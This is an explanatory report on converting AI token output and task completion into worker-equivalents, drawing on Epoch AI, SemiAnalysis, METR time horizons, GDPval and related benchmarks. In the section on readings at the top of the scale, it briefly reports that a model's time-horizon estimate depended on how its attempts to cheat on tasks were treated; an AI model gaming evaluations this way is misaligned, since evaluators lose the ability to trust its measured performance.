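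Epoch AI's model assumes that the chips process all input from scratch. In SemiAnalysis's agent workload, over 95% of the input comes from the cache, so the median request has only about 16 new input tokens per output token. But the language model must relate each new token to all 142,000 tokens in the session, so each one takes more computation. In chip time, this workload probably falls between the 25 to 1 and 128 to 1 cases. The example fleet would then produce between half a trillion and 6 trillion output tokens a day. At 23,000 to 100,000 output tokens per workday, that is equivalent to between 5 million and 260 million workers.

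### Using cost as a substitute for chip time

Few companies publish how much chip time a task takes, but token prices are usually available. Output tokens cost more than new input tokens, which cost more than cached input tokens, so the total price of a task's tokens can serve as a rough measure of chip time.

To apply this to the example fleet, we can assume it needs as many chips per token as OpenAI's fleet does in Epoch AI's estimate, which gives it the equivalent of about 505,000 H100s. If an H100 costs $3 an hour to run, the whole fleet costs about $36 million a day.

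A workday of SemiAnalysis's office tasks costs $7 to $30 at Anthropic's prices, which include a profit. Nishball and colleagues put Anthropic's gross margin on running its models at over 70%, so the computing costs at most about $2.10 to $9. Dividing $36 million by these amounts gives 4 to 17 million workers. This range is much narrower than the one from Epoch AI's serving model, but it depends on the assumed price of an H100 and on a margin that SemiAnalysis estimated from outside Anthropic.

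*Compute as People* uses a shorter version of the same calculation. By Milkweed's reading of METR's study, about $80 of tokens did work that would take a person 13 hours, or roughly $6 per human hour. Renting an H100 on Amazon's cloud cost about twice that per hour. An hour of expert labour was therefore equivalent to about half an hour on an H100, and a workday to about four H100-hours. At that rate, the example fleet equals 3 million workers.

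The half-hour figure combines two retail prices. At $3 per H100-hour instead of $12, $6 would buy two H100-hours, and the example fleet would equal only 760,000 workers. But the $6 includes the AI company's profit, and removing that would raise the number of workers again. If the profit margin were 70%, the computing for one human hour would cost $1.80, which at $3 per H100-hour buys 0.6 of an H100-hour, close to Milkweed's figure.

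Milkweed applied the result to Nvidia's installed chips worldwide, which at the end of 2024 came to about 4 million H100-equivalents, enough to do 8 million hours of human work every hour. Milkweed compared this with about a billion knowledge workers and concluded that existing chips could replace around 1% of them, even if AI could do every office task. If each person works eight hours a day, however, the chips would equal 24 million workers, or 2.4%.

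An H100-hour isn't a fixed quantity of work either. In SemiAnalysis's tests, the best arrangement of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips produced about 17 times as many tokens per second as the best arrangement of H100s. The difference rose to 32 times when the GB300s used a less precise number format that the H100 can't process directly. Epoch AI converts newer chips into H100-equivalents by arithmetic speed, so an estimate in those units may understate what a modern fleet can do.

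The table shows how the different measures convert the example fleet.

| Source of the divisor | One workday | Worker-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on software tasks (Epoch AI) | 0.8–8 million tokens | 2.5–25 million |
| SemiAnalysis tasks, all tokens | 7–30 million tokens | 0.7–2.9 million |
| SemiAnalysis tasks, output only | 23,000–100,000 tokens | 200–860 million |
| SemiAnalysis tasks, by computing cost | $2.10–$9 | 4–17 million |
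| *Compute as People* | 4 H100-hours | 3 million |

The two rows based on cost or chip time fall within the range from Epoch AI's task method. This mildly supports a figure of several million workers, but the estimates share some inputs. Epoch AI and Milkweed both rely on METR's tasks, and the last two rows use Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's hardware.

Prices per hour of human work also vary less than token counts do, by a factor of about 11 compared with 1,300 for the token counts in the table. At $10 per million tokens, GPT-5 costs $1 to $10 for a task that takes a person an hour. Milkweed's figure is $6, and the SemiAnalysis tasks cost $0.90 to $3.75.

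### Tokenizers and agent software

Even two counts of output tokens may not be comparable, because different models can have different tokenizers, the components that cut text into tokens, and these split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 a new tokenizer and said it could produce up to 35% more tokens for the same text. Jellyfish Research's *The Opus 4.7 Tokenizer Tax* reports that outside testers found increases of up to 46%.

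The gap between companies can be wider. DoiT, which sells cloud services, reports about 1.88 tokens per English word for Anthropic's recent models and 1.17 for GPT-5. At those rates, text that takes GPT-5 one million tokens would take Anthropic's Opus 5 about 1.6 million.

The fleet's output and the divisor should be counted with the same tokenizer. Suppose a test of GPT-5 gives a divisor of one million tokens, and the example fleet runs Opus 5. The fleet's 20 trillion tokens contain as much English text as 12.4 trillion GPT-5 tokens. If both models need the same number of words for the work, the fleet supplies 12.4 million workers, not the 20 million found by dividing its unconverted token count by the divisor.

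The software that runs the agent also affects the count. In a preliminary analysis, Kan and colleagues found that Codex uses less total input than Claude Code, which makes it cheaper. They argue that buyers should compare the cost per finished task rather than per token. Mythos, a larger Anthropic model, costs five times as much per token as Opus, but it can solve the same problem with fewer tokens, which cancels out much of the difference.

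### Eight short tasks and one long task

Multiplying the tokens for a one-hour task by eight assumes that token use grows in proportion to the length of the work. For agents, it often grows faster, because the model rereads a longer history at every step. If each step adds k tokens to the history, a session of n steps reads this many tokens in total:

k + 2k + 3k + … + nk = k × n × (n + 1) ÷ 2

Suppose an hour's work takes 50 steps, each step adds 2,000 tokens to the context, and the model reads the whole context at every step. The model then reads 2.55 million tokens in a one-hour session and about 20 million across eight separate sessions. If it does the same 400 steps in a single session, it reads 160 million, eight times as many, even if it writes the same amount.

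Cached tokens are cheap, but their cost adds up over long sessions. Alderson's *Watch out for cache read costs* compares sessions of 20 and 100 steps, assuming that all repeated text came from the cache. The longer session had five times as many steps but cost nine times as much with Opus 5 ($21.34 versus $2.32) and almost 17 times as much with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ($36.20 versus $2.16). Sol's cost rose so much partly because OpenAI charges higher rates once a request passes 272,000 input tokens.

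Agents can limit this growth by replacing old history with a summary, or by passing part of the job to subagents, which start with an empty history and report back. About 44% of the sessions that Quilici and colleagues published used at least one subagent. Starting again also uses tokens, because each new session may have to read the same background material. When a day's work has to stay in one long session, a divisor from one-hour tasks will probably be too low, making the worker count too high.

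### Estimates since 2025

01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) puts the number of AI workers worldwide at 6.8 million. This is close to Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI alone, but the two count different things. The newer estimate counts one worker for every 57.6 million output tokens per 160-hour month, or 2.9 million per workday. A model copy generating 100 tokens a second would produce exactly 57.6 million in that month, so the figure appears to be based on the model's speed rather than on completed tasks. If so, the 6.8 million is the number of copies running during office hours, and it doesn't measure how much human work each one does.

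Epoch AI's digital-worker estimate is based on GPT-5 and OpenAI's 2025 hardware, and the hardware figures are now out of date. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* suggests that OpenAI may have had slightly more computing power than Google DeepMind at the end of that year, when DeepMind had the equivalent of roughly 1 to 2.5 million H100s. In its serving model, Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of a given size grows 3.4-fold a year. If OpenAI's fleet grew at that rate, its 19 trillion tokens a day in October 2025 would have become about 65 trillion a year later. The divisors from GPT-5's software tasks would convert that to 8 to 81 million workers, if newer models use as many tokens per task as GPT-5 did.

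## Measuring whether AI completes the same work as people

A token count prices an attempt, whether or not the result is any good. If a model spends 300,000 tokens on a set of accounts and they don't balance, the tokens are gone and someone still has to do the accounts. A test of task parity looks at the result instead. People and models receive the same task, the same standard applies to both, and the AI gets credit for the human hours that each finished task would have taken. The worker count then comes from completed work:

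worker-equivalents = tasks completed to standard per day × human hours per task ÷ 8

An AI system that completes 4,000 tasks a day, each of which would take a skilled person two hours, does the work of 1,000 people working eight-hour days, regardless of how many tokens it uses. To predict how much a whole fleet of AI systems could complete, a forecaster still needs to know how many tokens each attempt takes. Parity tests measure the share of attempts that succeed and how long a skilled person would take to do each task the AI completes.

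### METR's time horizon

Most discussion of AI and human working time now relies on the time horizon, a measure that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR uses a suite of self-contained tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that can be checked automatically for success. The 2025 suite combined RE-Bench, a larger collection called HCAST and 66 short new tasks, and the later version 1.1 has 228 tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled contractors attempt most tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so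 if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where it has no reliable times, METR uses expert estimates or the times of its own quality testers.

A model then makes about six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. The curve can be written as:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)^b)

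Here t is the time the task takes a person, H is the 50% horizon and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the probability of success is one half, whatever the value of b. If H is four hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 16-hour one.

The curve averages over tasks that vary widely in difficulty for AI. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. GPT-5's horizon in that comparison was 2 hours 17 minutes.

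A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon shows which tasks a worker count can reasonably include, but not how large that count should be. A model with a 12-hour horizon might complete one 12-hour task a day or a million, depending on how many chips its owner has.

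Completing many short tasks also doesn't show that AI can complete a long one. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could work on them in parallel. In a long task, such as debugging a complex system, each fix reveals problems that only make sense to someone who knows what has already failed. A fleet of AIs could therefore complete short tasks that would take people millions of hours in total and still be unable to finish a project that takes one person a month.

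### Readings at the top of the scale

The 2025 paper put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the frontier horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

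The curve needs tasks on both sides of the 50% point, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little to set an upper limit on its ability. METR's confidence interval for it runs from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR described the measurement as "extremely noisy". The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and METR had to estimate the human time for most of them.

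Because there are so few hard tasks, small choices in the analysis have larger effects. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less. In June, it found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis from October, partly supports the basic approach. Overall, the time people took on a task was a good guide to how hard it was for AI, although the relationship had a kink between about 2 and 30 minutes.

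The worker count is less uncertain than the 13-fold interval for Opus 4.6, and how much less depends on task length. On a two-hour task, the curve with b at 1 gives a success rate of 71% if the horizon is 5 hours and 97% if it is 66 hours, which is a modest difference for a company whose work comes in two-hour pieces. For a 40-hour project, the rates are 11% and 62%, so the worker count could differ almost sixfold.

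METR responded in November 2026 with a broader set of tests, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says the update includes more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than any in the original suite. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that require judgment than on coding. The lengths of the new long tasks are again estimates, so human times at the top of the extended scale remain uncertain.

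### Whose time counts as human time

Most of METR's contractors attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they average about five years of relevant experience. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the sample is very small and biased towards METR's professional peers. For converting AI output into a number of workers, though, the contractors' unfamiliarity with the tasks may matter more than how many of them there are. They see each task for the first time, whereas most employees already know the project, the code and the people who wrote it. METR suggests interpreting a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

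Kwa and colleagues measured this effect on a handful of issues from METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to resolve them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam similarly puts the gap between a generally skilled programmer and an expert in the specific field at up to tenfold.

This difference changes the worker count proportionally. Suppose an AI system completes a million tasks a day, each of which would take a contractor ten hours. That work counts as 10 million hours, or 1.25 million workers. If a maintainer could do each task in one hour, the same work counts as only 125,000 workers.

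Both counts can be correct, depending on whose work the AI is being compared with. A company that would otherwise hire freelancers saves the freelancers' time. A laboratory that wants to know how many of its own engineers the AI could match should use the engineers' time, which gives a much smaller number. Familiarity with a project could also help the AI. An agent with access to the project's notes and history might complete tasks it now fails. This would raise the number of finished tasks but not the hours credited for each.

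METR's average time creates a bias in the opposite direction because it excludes attempts in which people gave up or got the wrong answer. On hard tasks, the remaining times come from the more capable contractors, and a typical worker might need longer.

### From completed tasks to workers

To convert the example fleet's output, suppose it works all day on programming tasks that take a contractor two hours. Epoch AI's range for GPT-5 was 100,000 to one million output tokens per human hour. A value of 300,000, near the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, gives 600,000 tokens per attempt. Suppose also that half the attempts succeed, as they would for a model with a two-hour horizon.

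| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per day | 600,000 output tokens each | 33 million |
| Completed tasks | Half of the attempts succeed | 17 million |
| Human hours credited | Two hours per completed task | 33 million |
| Worker-equivalents | Eight hours per workday | 4.2 million |

This equals 4.8 million tokens per workday, twice what the token count alone would give, because half the tokens went into failed attempts. The full range of 100,000 to one million tokens per hour gives between 1.25 million and 12.5 million workers. Using maintainers' times instead lowers the central figure to between 230,000 and 830,000 workers.

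The calculation also assumes that failed attempts use as many tokens as successful ones, that checking the results takes no human time, and that a user would accept everything that passes the automatic check. The last assumption is generous, because METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when reviewers judge the work as a whole. If reviewers rejected half of the results that pass the automatic check, the count would fall to 2.1 million.

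Demand is another limit, because no company has 33 million separate two-hour programming tasks to do each day. The 4.2 million figure is what the fleet could do if someone had already divided a very large amount of work into suitable pieces, which also takes work.

### Judging finished work

Several tests use human graders rather than automatic checks to decide whether the AI has matched a human result. In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI asked professionals from 44 occupations to write tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a legal brief, an engineering drawing or a nursing care plan. They had an average of 14 years' experience, and the tasks took them about seven hours on average. Graders from the same occupation then compared the human result with a model's, without knowing which was which.

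The score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work wins or ties. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored just under 50%. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4. Two people who did equally good work would each win half of the comparisons that weren't ties, so a score of about 50% indicates rough parity.

A grader's preference doesn't show whether either document is usable. The losing document may have been acceptable, and the winning one may contain an error that its user would have to correct. Crediting the AI with seven hours for every win or tie could therefore understate or overstate the work it completed. It also treats a comparison of single documents as a measure of the whole job, which includes the conversations in which someone decided what the document should contain.

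The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, is a harder test. Its 240 projects are jobs that freelancers had already completed, in fields including architecture, animation, video production and game development. The freelancers took a mean of about 29 hours per project and a median of 11.5. An AI system receives the original brief and files, and evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. Manus, the best agent at launch, met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. That result is from October 2025, so it describes a much older generation of agents.

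Manus completed 2.5% of the 240 projects, or six. If those six were of average length, Manus would get credit for about 170 of the nearly 7,000 human hours. The true figure was probably smaller, because agents are more likely to finish short projects.

GPT-5 scored about 40% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index, both within weeks of the tests' release. Longer projects account for only some of this more than twentyfold gap. On METR's curve, a model with a three-hour horizon and b = 1 would succeed on 30% of seven-hour tasks and 9% of 29-hour tasks, a threefold drop.

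The type of work probably explains much of the rest. GDPval's tasks usually end in a document, spreadsheet or presentation, which language models can produce directly. Many of the freelance projects require specialised visual or audio software and several files that work together. One missing or corrupted file can make a whole project unacceptable, even if the agent did most of it well. A company would get a very different worker count depending on which score it used as its success rate, and neither count would be right for work that resembles only part of the test.

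*RE-Bench* (Wijk and colleagues, 2024), an earlier test from METR, compared people and AI given equal time. It contains seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, such as making a program run faster or training a better model within fixed limits. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With a total of two hours per problem, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the best agent.

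These results no longer show what AI can do, but they show why there may be no single rate for converting AI work into human work. The agents tried many ideas quickly and then stopped improving, while people made better use of the extra time. A worker count based on the first two hours would have valued an agent above a human expert, but one based on 32 hours would have valued it below. The scores also can't be read as numbers of workers, because four average researchers working separately on a difficult problem may never reach four times the score of one.

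### Estimating the human time behind real requests

Benchmarks use a fixed set of tasks, which may not resemble what people ask AI to do. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, instead studied how people used OpenAI's Codex. They had a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, estimate how many minutes of active work each request in a sample of Codex conversations would take an experienced person without AI. The estimate excluded waiting, approvals and the agent's running time.

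By this measure, people were delegating longer work. The share of sampled users who made at least one request that would have taken a person eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. The sample covered 0.1% of individual account holders who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data.

The figures count users who made at least one long request, so they don't show what share of the requests were long. They also count what people asked for, whether or not Codex delivered it. A user who asks for a complete application and gets a broken one still counts as having delegated more than eight hours of work. To turn the estimates into worker-equivalents, someone would have to add up the human time for every request whose result the user accepted.

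Johnston and colleagues checked the estimates against 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. The estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers. This shows that GPT-5 mini can usually distinguish long problems from short ones, but not that its estimates are accurate in minutes. If it doubled every estimate, the correlation would stay the same, but a worker count based on the estimates would double. Its estimates were longer than the fastest solvers' times, as expected in a comparison with elite competitors. Codeforces problems are also much more self-contained than most requests at work. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes the thresholds as directional rather than exact.

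The study's other measure, running time, is easier to mistake for labour. Codex ran for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026 for the median OpenAI employee. For employees at the 99th percentile, it had recently run for about 71 hours a day, which is possible because the total adds together agents working at the same time. Dividing 71 hours by an eight-hour workday gives nearly nine, which has no clear meaning as a number of extra workers because running time includes gaps of up to 30 minutes between responses, when the agent may be waiting for a program to finish.

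An hour of running time can also represent very different amounts of human work. If an agent completes two-hour tasks in 30 minutes and the user accepts them all, 71 hours of running time replace 284 hours of human work, or about 35 workdays. If the user accepts only one result in 20, the same 71 hours replace fewer than two workdays, before subtracting the time spent checking the other 19.

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this equals 24.8 hours of combined agent running time and doesn't mean that AI did three days of human research.

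### Work that is hard to specify, time or grade

Task parity requires a clear task, a known time for a human to complete it, and a way to tell whether the result is good enough. Much of what people do at work lacks at least one of these. Lee notes that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, that goals change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the finished work is good. Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. None of METR's tasks involves other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few heavily penalise a single mistake.

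This selection favours AI because training by trial and error works best where a computer can check the answer, and such tasks are also the easiest to put in a benchmark. OpenAI's measurements of its own agents suggest how much difference this makes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 they completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, although METR had given Opus 4.6 a 12-hour horizon eight months earlier. The choice of people used to estimate human time probably explains part of that gap, since OpenAI's researchers know their own systems better than METR's contractors know the test problems.

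METR's November tests included some work that is harder to check. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. The strict parity credit for these designs is therefore zero hours, however many tokens the models used. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Even this test worked only because METR's staff could recognise a useful evaluation. Choosing a research direction is harder to score, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good, and nobody will know how the alternatives would have turned out. There is also no standard time for a person to make such a decision. A researcher may make it in an afternoon after ten years in the field, and crediting an AI with four hours for the same decision would leave out most of what the person contributed.

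## How longer reasoning changes the count

Converting tokens to workdays at a fixed rate works only if a model uses about the same number of tokens each time it does the same task. That stopped being a safe assumption in September 2024, when OpenAI previewed o1, the first reasoning model. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. The output tokens a model generates while doing this are called reasoning tokens, and it can generate thousands of them before giving a one-line answer.

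Suppose a company switches to a model that uses ten times as many tokens per question, and buys enough chips to keep answering the same questions. Its daily token output rises tenfold. A count based on human thinking rates also rises tenfold, because it divides that output by the same human rate as before. A count based on completed tasks stays the same, apart from any questions the new model gets right and the old one got wrong. If the company buys no more chips, the thinking-rate count doesn't change, even though the company now answers only a tenth as many questions.

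### One model with and without reasoning

Users of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, can turn its extended reasoning on or off. Epoch AI recorded its average response length and score in both modes on three sets of questions, allowing 64,000 tokens when reasoning was on.

| Questions | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Increase in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science, multiple choice) | 591 tokens, 66% correct | 13,013 tokens, 77% correct | 22-fold |
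| MATH level 5 (school competition maths) | 823 tokens, 68% correct | 13,667 tokens, 91% correct | 17-fold |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition maths) | 1,436 tokens, 22% correct | 26,990 tokens, 58% correct | 19-fold |

On the science questions, turning reasoning on used 22 times as many tokens and produced 17% more correct answers. In a full day of answering such questions, the example fleet would get about 22 billion right with reasoning off and 1.2 billion with it on. The thinking-rate method gives 82 million workers in both cases.

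The AIME, an American school maths competition, allows three hours for 15 problems, so a contestant working at that pace would get through 40 in an eight-hour workday. Claude 3.7 Sonnet needs about 57,000 tokens for 40 problems with reasoning off and 1.1 million with it on. The example fleet would therefore equal roughly 350 million contestants with reasoning off and 19 million with it on. Counting only correct answers narrows the gap to 77 million against 11 million, which is still a sevenfold difference.

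The extra tokens can improve accuracy. The share of correct answers on the mock AIME more than doubled, and quick wrong answers cannot substitute for a right one, however many there are. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, would have needed about nine times as much training computation to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. The benefit varies by task. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI compared showed essentially no improvement, and the gains were slight in writing fiction and in guessing where a photograph was taken. On such tasks, longer reasoning raises a thinking-rate count but barely changes the useful output.

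Newer models offer more than two reasoning settings. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, has five, from no reasoning to "xhigh". Kan and colleagues describe the choice of setting as a trade between cost and capability. A token count for a task is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the setting.

### Growth in response length

Responses were getting longer even before reasoning models. In Epoch AI's records, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 216 tokens per GPQA Diamond question, and GPT-4.1 averaged 797 in April 2025. On MATH level 5, the average rose from 349 to 1,300. Both averages nearly quadrupled in 22 months, or about doubled each year. Scores also rose, from 31% to 67% on GPQA Diamond and from 23% to 83% on MATH level 5.

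Reasoning training made token counts grow much faster. Two days after GPT-4.1, OpenAI released o3, which at its high setting averaged 7,607 tokens per question on GPQA Diamond and scored 82%. Token counts for Anthropic's models rose even faster. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet used 354 tokens per science question, and four months later Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on used 37 times as many.

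Much of this length is unnecessary. Nous Research, a developer of open models, asked a range of models simple questions such as the capital of Australia. Its *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* reports that every model answered correctly but that reasoning models used hundreds of tokens on average. At Steinhardt's rate of about 500 tokens a minute, 300 tokens count as about 35 seconds of human thought, for a fact that most people either recall at once or don't know.

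Token use also differs between companies' models. According to The Decoder's *Higher token consumption can reduce the efficiency of open reasoning models*, models such as DeepSeek and Qwen used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as OpenAI's models and Grok 4 in the Nous Research tests, and up to ten times as many on simple knowledge questions. If two companies each produced 20 trillion tokens a day, one could be answering several times as many questions as the other.

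The 2026 figures mostly measure how heavily people use AI agents, not how long a single response is. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about once a month. A year of growth at that rate would multiply use by 4,096. Epoch AI separately estimated in November that capacity for running agents had grown only 4.6-fold in a year, so use can't keep doubling monthly for long unless other uses shrink.

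Several changes contribute to the rise in spending. The researchers may be giving agents more or longer tasks, running more agents at once or choosing higher effort settings, and only some of these increase the work done. If a fleet's capacity and the tokens per workday both grew 4.6-fold, the fleet would supply no additional workers.

### Harder tasks and larger token budgets

Models use more tokens on harder problems. At its high setting, o3 averaged 3,219 tokens on MATH level 5, 7,607 on GPQA Diamond and 13,525 on the mock AIME. The increase is much larger for agents, because on a hard task they usually have to read more files, run more commands and undo more failed fixes.

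METR's charts of time horizon against token use show that, on whole tasks, an agent's horizon rises with its token allowance and then flattens. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord noted that in METR's chart for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, o1 did better than the newer o3 and GPT-5 when all three had few tokens. Models with more reasoning training may need a larger allowance before they pull ahead.

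METR put the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. A crude estimate of the agent's rate of work divides the number of tokens it was allowed by 2.7 hours. If the allowance were 20 million tokens per task, a workday would come to 59 million tokens, and the example fleet would equal about 340,000 workers. The range in the horizon alone would put that number anywhere from 156,000 to 730,000.

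But a task may need far fewer tokens than the allowance. METR told Ord that its headline figures are meant to show the best performance a model can reach at any cost, so it lets agents run until their results stop improving. The total is sometimes barely enough to reach that level and sometimes many times more than enough. If the agent in the example could have reached the same horizon with 2 million tokens, a workday would be 5.9 million tokens and the fleet would equal 3.4 million workers. A count based on the allowance would then be too low by a factor of ten, only because of how METR set up the test.

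### Ord on the hourly cost of agents

Ord wanted to know whether AI agents are becoming more expensive relative to the people whose work they do. Over the seven years of METR's trend, he notes, models have grown about 4,000-fold in size and the number of tokens they generate per task about 100,000-fold. Efficiency gains have offset some of that. To see how much, he defined an hourly cost:

hourly cost = cost of a task at the model's 50% time horizon ÷ hours the task takes a person

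If a model spends $20 on a task that takes a person two hours, its hourly cost is $10, however quickly it finishes. This hourly cost is closely related to the divisor in a worker count because, at a fixed price per token, an agent that costs twice as much per human hour uses twice as many tokens per workday.

Ord's data came from a chart on METR's page for GPT-5, which plots time horizon against dollars spent, both on logarithmic scales. On this chart, every constant hourly cost is a straight line with a slope of 1. Human performance roughly follows such a line, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much in wages as a one-hour task. For AI agents, the horizon at first grows faster than spending, then more slowly, and finally hardly at all. Ord calls the point of lowest hourly cost the "sweet spot". He places the start of the plateau where the slope falls to one tenth, so that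 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. If the slope stayed at one tenth, doubling the horizon would take about a thousand times as much money.

| Model | Cheaper point on the curve | Near the limit of its ability |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | $0.40 an hour | $13 an hour |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | $13 an hour, on 45-minute tasks | $120 an hour, on two-hour tasks |
| o3 (OpenAI) | $40 an hour | $350 an hour, on 1.5-hour tasks |
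| Human engineer | $120 an hour | about the same |

At these rates, running GPT-5 costs about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour task, which is nearly 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long. The agent also fails half the time on tasks at its horizon, so the cost per success is higher still.

Models on the chart with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at the plateau. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and that part of METR's trend reflects spending that cannot keep growing. If he is right, agents will be able to do a task long before it makes economic sense to use them, and the delay will get longer.

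The evidence for rising costs over time is weaker than the evidence for steep costs within one model. Ord didn't plot hourly cost against release date, and the chart includes few models. Grok 4 came out after o3 and was a hundred times cheaper at its sweet spot. Ord doubted the OpenAI prices because METR had estimated them from the cost of o1, and he thought the true figures might be several times lower. Some of the curves also jump at the end because the agent didn't submit its answer until its allowance ran out, which makes the start of the plateau hard to locate.

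The shape of the curves, with returns to spending diminishing faster for agents than for people, has held up better. METR (2026) draws them this way in a July 2026 note on measuring model ability, and considers this accurate for most present tasks, though it could change. A worker count would therefore be too high if it applied a divisor from easy tasks to tasks near the limit, even for the same model.

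Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons a task can cost more. The AI may be doing a larger job, which would also cost more if a person did it, or it may be using more computation relative to what a person would cost. Suppose an engineer charges $100 an hour and this year's model does a one-hour task for $5. If next year's model does a ten-hour task for $50, the bill is ten times larger, but the AI still costs 5% of the human price and tokens per workday stay the same. If the ten-hour task costs $500, the AI costs 50% of the human price and a workday takes ten times as many tokens. The worker count falls only in the second case. Ord's hourly cost already adjusts for the size of the job, but most companies see only a rising total bill for AI, which doesn't make that adjustment.

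### The same task with fewer tokens

The number of tokens needed for work that models could already do has been falling quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), written in reply to Ord, gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens at its high setting to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score at its low setting with about 5 million.

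The number of tokens fell by a factor of almost nine, but the cost fell only threefold because each GPT-5.2 token was more expensive. If prices reflect chip time, the same chips produce only about a third as many GPT-5.2 tokens, so the worker count rises about threefold. Someone who updated the number of tokens per worker but not the fleet's token output would instead find nearly nine times as many workers.

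From this and similar cases, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. Part of the fall comes from smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones, and part from better chips and software. These make each token cheaper, so they increase the fleet output used in the worker count. More concise reasoning instead lowers the divisor. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, reasoned much more briefly than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

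Developers report similar savings on coding:

- OpenAI found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at medium effort, beat its predecessor on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, with 30% fewer reasoning tokens.
- Anthropic's launch figures for Claude Opus 4.5 showed it matching high scores of the earlier Sonnet 4.5 on the same benchmark with roughly a fifth to a quarter of the tokens.
- OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-5.4 with fewer tokens. Its price per token was twice as high, so a customer saves money only on tasks where it uses less than half as many.

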